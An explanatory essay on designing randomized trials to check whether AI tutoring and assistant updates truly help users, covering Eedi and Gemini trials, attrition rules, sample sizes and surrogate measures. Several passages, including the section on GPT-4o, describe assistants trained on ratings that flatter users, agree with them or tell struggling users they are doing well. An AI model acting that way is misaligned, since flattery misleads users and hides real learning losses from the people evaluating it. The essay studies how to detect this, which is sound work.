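*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial with 165 students at five UK schools who used Eedi, a mathematics platform. After getting the first question in a unit wrong, 91 students always received a written hint, and the other 74 chatted with a tutor. The platform randomly assigned each chat to one of two conditions: a human tutor working alone, or a human tutor checking messages drafted by LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. Tutors sent about three-quarters of the drafts unchanged.

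| Correct answers | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, checked by a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question again | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Human tutors beat hints by 26 points on the repeated question but by less than 5 on the next topic, so measuring only the repeated question, which is quicker, would have made tutoring look far more valuable. LearnLM beat human tutors by 5.5 points on the next topic, but the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so the difference may be due to chance.

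Switching the same students between human tutors and LearnLM made good use of a small sample, but it couldn't show the effect of a whole term with LearnLM. A student who learned something from LearnLM on Monday would still know it when chatting with a human tutor on Tuesday. Flattery might also build up over weeks, so an assistant company should keep each person on one model throughout the trial.

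The second Eedi trial does this. According to the registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), each student gets one kind of help for a full term and then takes an independent test. Two of the four groups use different versions of the AI tutor, and only one version receives information about the student's past work. Eedi's *Launched* reports 1,525 students.

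If the new assistant also has a better memory and fresher data, comparing it with the old one tests the whole update. To find out what training on feedback did, the company needs a third group of users, whose assistant has every change except the thumbs-up reward.

### Including people who barely used it

The company should keep everyone in their assigned group when it compares results, including people who opened the assistant once and gave up. Under What Works Clearinghouse (2022) rules, dropping participants for using a program too little compromises a randomized trial.

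*Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. For eight weeks, half of the classrooms used Guided Learning in half of their mathematics lessons. Guided Learning is a feature of Google's Gemini assistant that mostly asks questions instead of giving solutions. An outside firm wrote and scored the tests. The intention-to-treat gain was 0.258 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488.

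About 69% of students in the Gemini classrooms reached the 12 hours that the researchers had asked for. The researchers put the gain from completing those hours at 0.380 SD, close to what simple division gives:

0.258 / 0.69 = 0.37 SD

The 0.380 SD estimate assumes that students who did fewer than 12 hours gained nothing from them, and it is too high if they gained something. A school deciding whether to adopt the program should expect an effect closer to the first, lower figure, because some of its students will also do fewer than 12 hours.

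The trial compared Gemini with ordinary lessons, so it doesn't show whether one version of Gemini teaches better than another. Google also replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with 3.0 Pro after six weeks, which is realistic for a product trial but would spoil a comparison of two models.

### How many people to recruit

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the 5% significance level, each group needs

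n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d², or about 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

| Effect size | Quiz results needed per group | People to assign per group if 40% take the quiz |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | 392 | 980 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,568 | 3,920 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,272 | 15,680 |

The median effect in Kraft's collection of school trials was 0.10 SD, and two versions of the same assistant may well differ by less than that.

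A test before the trial starts can reduce these numbers. If it explains half of the variation in final scores, the company needs half as many results. Eedi Labs assumed this for its second trial and still expected only a 58.6% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between its two AI versions.

Recruiting the right people matters even more. Suppose the new model improves tax knowledge by 0.20 SD, but only among the one user in ten who asks about tax. The average effect across all users is then 0.02 SD, and the company would need 39,200 results per group to detect it. It would need 392 per group if it recruited only people who said beforehand that they wanted to learn about tax.

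### When most people skip the quiz

Assigning 3,920 people per group makes up for those who skip the quiz, but the 40% who take it may not be typical. Suppose the two models teach equally well, and that half of the users are strong and would score 0.3 SD above average, while the other half are weak and would score 0.3 SD below.

| | Strong users who take the quiz | Weak users who take the quiz | Average score of those who take it |
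|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 40% | 0.000 SD |
| New model | 50% | 30% | +0.075 SD |

The new model might tell struggling users that they are doing brilliantly, so they skip the quiz. The model would then appear to teach better, even though the same share of each group, 40%, took the quiz. With 1,568 results per group, this false gain would be statistically significant more often than not. Recruiting more people would only make the company more confident in the false result.

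The What Works Clearinghouse calls the loss of participants *attrition*, and rates it as high if it could bias a result by 0.05 standard deviations or more. Its reviewers look at the share of participants missing overall and at the difference in that share between the groups. They apply a stricter, "cautious" limit when the program could affect who stays, and a looser, "optimistic" one when that is unlikely.

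| Missing overall | Largest gap allowed, cautious | Largest gap allowed, optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3 points | 10.9 points |
| 40% | 2.6 points | 6.0 points |
| 57% | 0.0 points | 2.1 points |
| 60% | Always too high | 1.4 points |

An assistant trained to please people could easily affect who stays in the trial, so the cautious limit is appropriate. The tax trial would therefore have high attrition even if both groups responded at the same rate. Estimating the missing scores wouldn't lower the attrition, because the reviewers still count those people as missing.

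A trial with high attrition can still meet the standards "with reservations" if the people in each group who took the final test were similar at the start. Their average scores on a relevant earlier test can differ by up to 0.05 SD without adjustment. Researchers must adjust for a difference between 0.05 and 0.25 SD, and the trial doesn't meet the standards if the difference is larger. If the strong and weak users in the example differed by 0.6 SD at the start, an earlier test would show the gap of 0.075 SD between the groups, and adjusting for it would remove the false gain. Adjusting wouldn't help if people skipped the quiz because of something that happened during the trial, such as losing interest.

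A better solution is to lose fewer people. The rules don't count people as missing if researchers leave them out at random, so the company could randomly choose 1,742 people from each group and spend its money on reminders and payments for them. If 90% take the quiz, it gets the 1,568 results it needs from each group, with far less risk of bias. Low attrition is possible in schools. Among students who took the first test in the Sierra Leone trial, 9.3% of the comparison group and 6.7% of the Gemini group missed the last one.

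These rules come from version 5.0 of the handbook, which the What Works Clearinghouse's *Handbooks & Reviewer Resources* lists as current. Their future is uncertain because, according to the Council for Exceptional Children, a report to the US Department of Education recommended limiting the Clearinghouse to practice guides and tools.

### Choosing the outcome in advance

If a company compares two equally good models on 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one difference looks significant is

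1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The designers of a trial should name one main outcome before it starts and publish the plan. The Sierra Leone researchers had planned to report separate results for five areas of mathematics but found that the test had too few questions on each. They said so in their report, and anyone can check the original plan in a public registry.

The plan should also state which result would stop a release. With 1,568 results per group, the margin of error is about 0.07 SD, so there could be a loss of that size even if the trial finds "no significant difference". To have a good chance of ruling out a loss of 0.05 SD, a company needs about 6,272 results per group, assuming the models are in fact equally good.

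### Vulnerable and heavy users

If 5% of users are especially vulnerable, a trial with 1,568 results per group includes only about 78 of them in each. It would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect on them only if the effect was at least about 0.45 SD. The company can recruit extra vulnerable users and randomly assign them separately. Detecting an effect of 0.20 SD would then take 392 results from these users per group.

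In Sierra Leone, the gain was about 0.45 SD for students who started one standard deviation above the average and 0.06 SD for those who started one below. Eighth-graders with Gemini scored about 0.35 SD higher than those without it, while seventh-graders scored 0.08 SD lower. Only 16 of the classrooms were seventh-grade, so the loss may not reflect Gemini itself, but a school with mostly seventh-graders would still want to know about it. J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* describes a larger Eedi trial, planned for 2026–27 with around 5,900 students. It will examine the effect on low-income students, so differences between groups will be a main focus.

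The simplest way to compare heavy users of the two models is to define them by how much they used the assistant before the trial. If they are defined by their use during the trial and the new model is more engaging, some people will become heavy users because of the new model, and the two groups will contain different kinds of people.

When the behavior appears only during the trial, researchers can estimate who in the other group would have behaved the same way. Vanacore (2024) did this in *Nuances in Efficacy of Computer-Based Learning Platforms*, using data from a trial of three mathematics programs. One was ASSISTments, a free homework platform that lets researchers run randomized experiments inside ordinary assignments. Vanacore studied students who "game the system" by using hints and feedback to get right answers without learning. The students who do this most may learn more when they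 have to wait for hints and feedback. An assistant company could use a similar platform to test whether people who always ask for the finished answer would benefit from getting it later.

### Checking quick measures against slow trials

A company can't run a seven-week trial for every small change, but it can use occasional trials to check whether its quick measures are reliable. For each past change tested, it can compare the effect on thumbs-up ratings with the effect on quiz scores. The figures here are invented.

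| Past change | Effect on thumbs-up rate | Effect on delayed quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer explanations | +2.0 points | +0.08 SD |
| Fewer factual errors | +1.0 points | +0.06 SD |
| Replies in the user's language | +1.5 points | +0.05 SD |
| Warmer tone | +2.5 points | 0.00 SD |
| More agreement with users | +3.0 points | −0.06 SD |
| More practice questions | −1.0 points | +0.07 SD |

A company that released every change that raised ratings would have made five of these six changes, three of which improved learning. It would have rejected the practice questions, which also improved learning. Across the six changes, the correlation between the effect on ratings and the effect on learning is −0.67.

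This is a better check than comparing individual users' ratings with their scores, because the company assigned each change at random. But if one group happens to include keener users, both its ratings and its scores will be higher, which makes ratings look more trustworthy than they are. The company can avoid this by measuring ratings in one random half of each group and quiz scores in the other. It also needs to test dozens of changes, because the chance error in each quiz result may be as large as the effect.

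Several quick measures together may predict the outcome better than one. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine short-term results into a prediction of the long-term outcome, then compare the average prediction in the two groups. They reported in an earlier version that, in a job training experiment in California, employment in the first six quarters could replace nine years of data, with standard errors 35% smaller. The method relies on Prentice's condition, so it fails if a change affects the outcome in a way the short-term measures miss. For the tax trial, a short quiz after three days would probably be more useful to include than any number of ratings.

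Netflix's 95% agreement between early and later decisions includes the many versions that failed both times. *PROXIMA* (2026) reports that only 79% of the versions that the early prediction would have launched also qualified on the later results. It also proposes looking for groups of users for whom a quick measure fails, which matters if a small minority rewards harmful advice.

A company has to repeat the check as its models change, especially once it trains a model to raise the quick measure. Meta's 0.95 correlation between predicted and actual hearts can't replace that check.

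### What a trial would have shown about GPT-4o

With about 500 million weekly users, OpenAI could easily have found 7,840 people for two groups of 3,920. A mathematics test might have shown no harm from flattery, but a task such as finding the flaw in a business plan after discussing it with ChatGPT would have had a better chance of revealing it.

With 392 results per group, OpenAI would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 SD, the size of the loss in social satisfaction in Ibrahim's three-week experiment. But the March version of GPT-4o was already sycophantic, so the difference between it and the April version may have been smaller than that. A trial against the previous model can't detect a fault that both models share, so OpenAI would also have needed to compare the April version with a less flattering one.

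The trial would almost certainly have missed rare crises. If nobody among 3,920 users has one, the true rate could still be as high as about

3 / 3,920 = 1 in 1,300

which would be some 380,000 people among 500 million. To find such cases, a company has to search a far larger number of conversations for signs of danger and follow up the serious ones.

A sycophancy test could also have revealed the most blatant flattery in a day, without a seven-week trial. A trial is more useful for detecting subtler changes that nobody complains about, such as explanations that feel clear but teach less.

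### Speed, cost, privacy and consent

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks. A seven-week trial before each update would leave little time for anything else, and the model might be out of date when the results came in. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), on the Netflix tests, argues that running more tests quickly can be worth more than measuring long-term effects directly. That is a good argument where a company has shown that its quick measures predict the long-term outcome, but assistant companies haven't published evidence that their quick measures predict whether users benefit.

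A company can save time by releasing an update once it passes the quick checks, while keeping a small random group on the old model for seven weeks. If the new model turns out to be worse, the company can withdraw it or at least avoid repeating the mistake. This is a poor choice for an update that might seriously harm people, since most users would have it before the results arrived. Marking also has to be quick. Data collection in Sierra Leone ended on December 10, 2025, according to the AEA RCT Registry, but the report is dated May 15, 2026, five months later.

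The direct cost is modest for a large company. Paying $50 to each of 3,136 people who take the quiz costs $156,800, plus the cost of staff time and running the old model. At that rate, checking a quick measure across 30 past changes would cost about $4.7 million in payments, so a company might test only its larger updates this way and build up the collection over several years.

The main comparison needs only each person's group and quiz score, which makes privacy easier to protect. In Sierra Leone, the researchers removed identifying details from students' chats before analyzing them. They couldn't link chats to individual scores because students shared devices, but they could still measure the overall gain. To learn which kinds of conversation helped, a company would have to link chats to scores, and it should ask permission for that separately.

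People can also consent without learning which model they have. Students in the first Eedi trial agreed to take part and knew that their tutors might use AI, but nothing on the screen showed when a tutor was using it. In Sierra Leone, parents consented, students agreed, and an ethics committee reviewed the plan. A company should ask for consent before assigning anyone to a model, so that refusals can't make the two groups different. Those who agree may still differ from other users, which limits how widely the result applies.

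Researchers should ask each user for consent, even though companies run ordinary A/B tests without doing so. Measuring whether a change helps people is no more intrusive in itself than making the change, but a follow-up about someone's health or marriage collects information that the company wouldn't otherwise have. Consent is hardest to get from some of the people who most need protection, such as someone who is becoming delusional during long conversations. A company shouldn't enroll them just to fill a group, and for them it will have to rely more on simulated conversations, clinicians' advice and careful monitoring after release.
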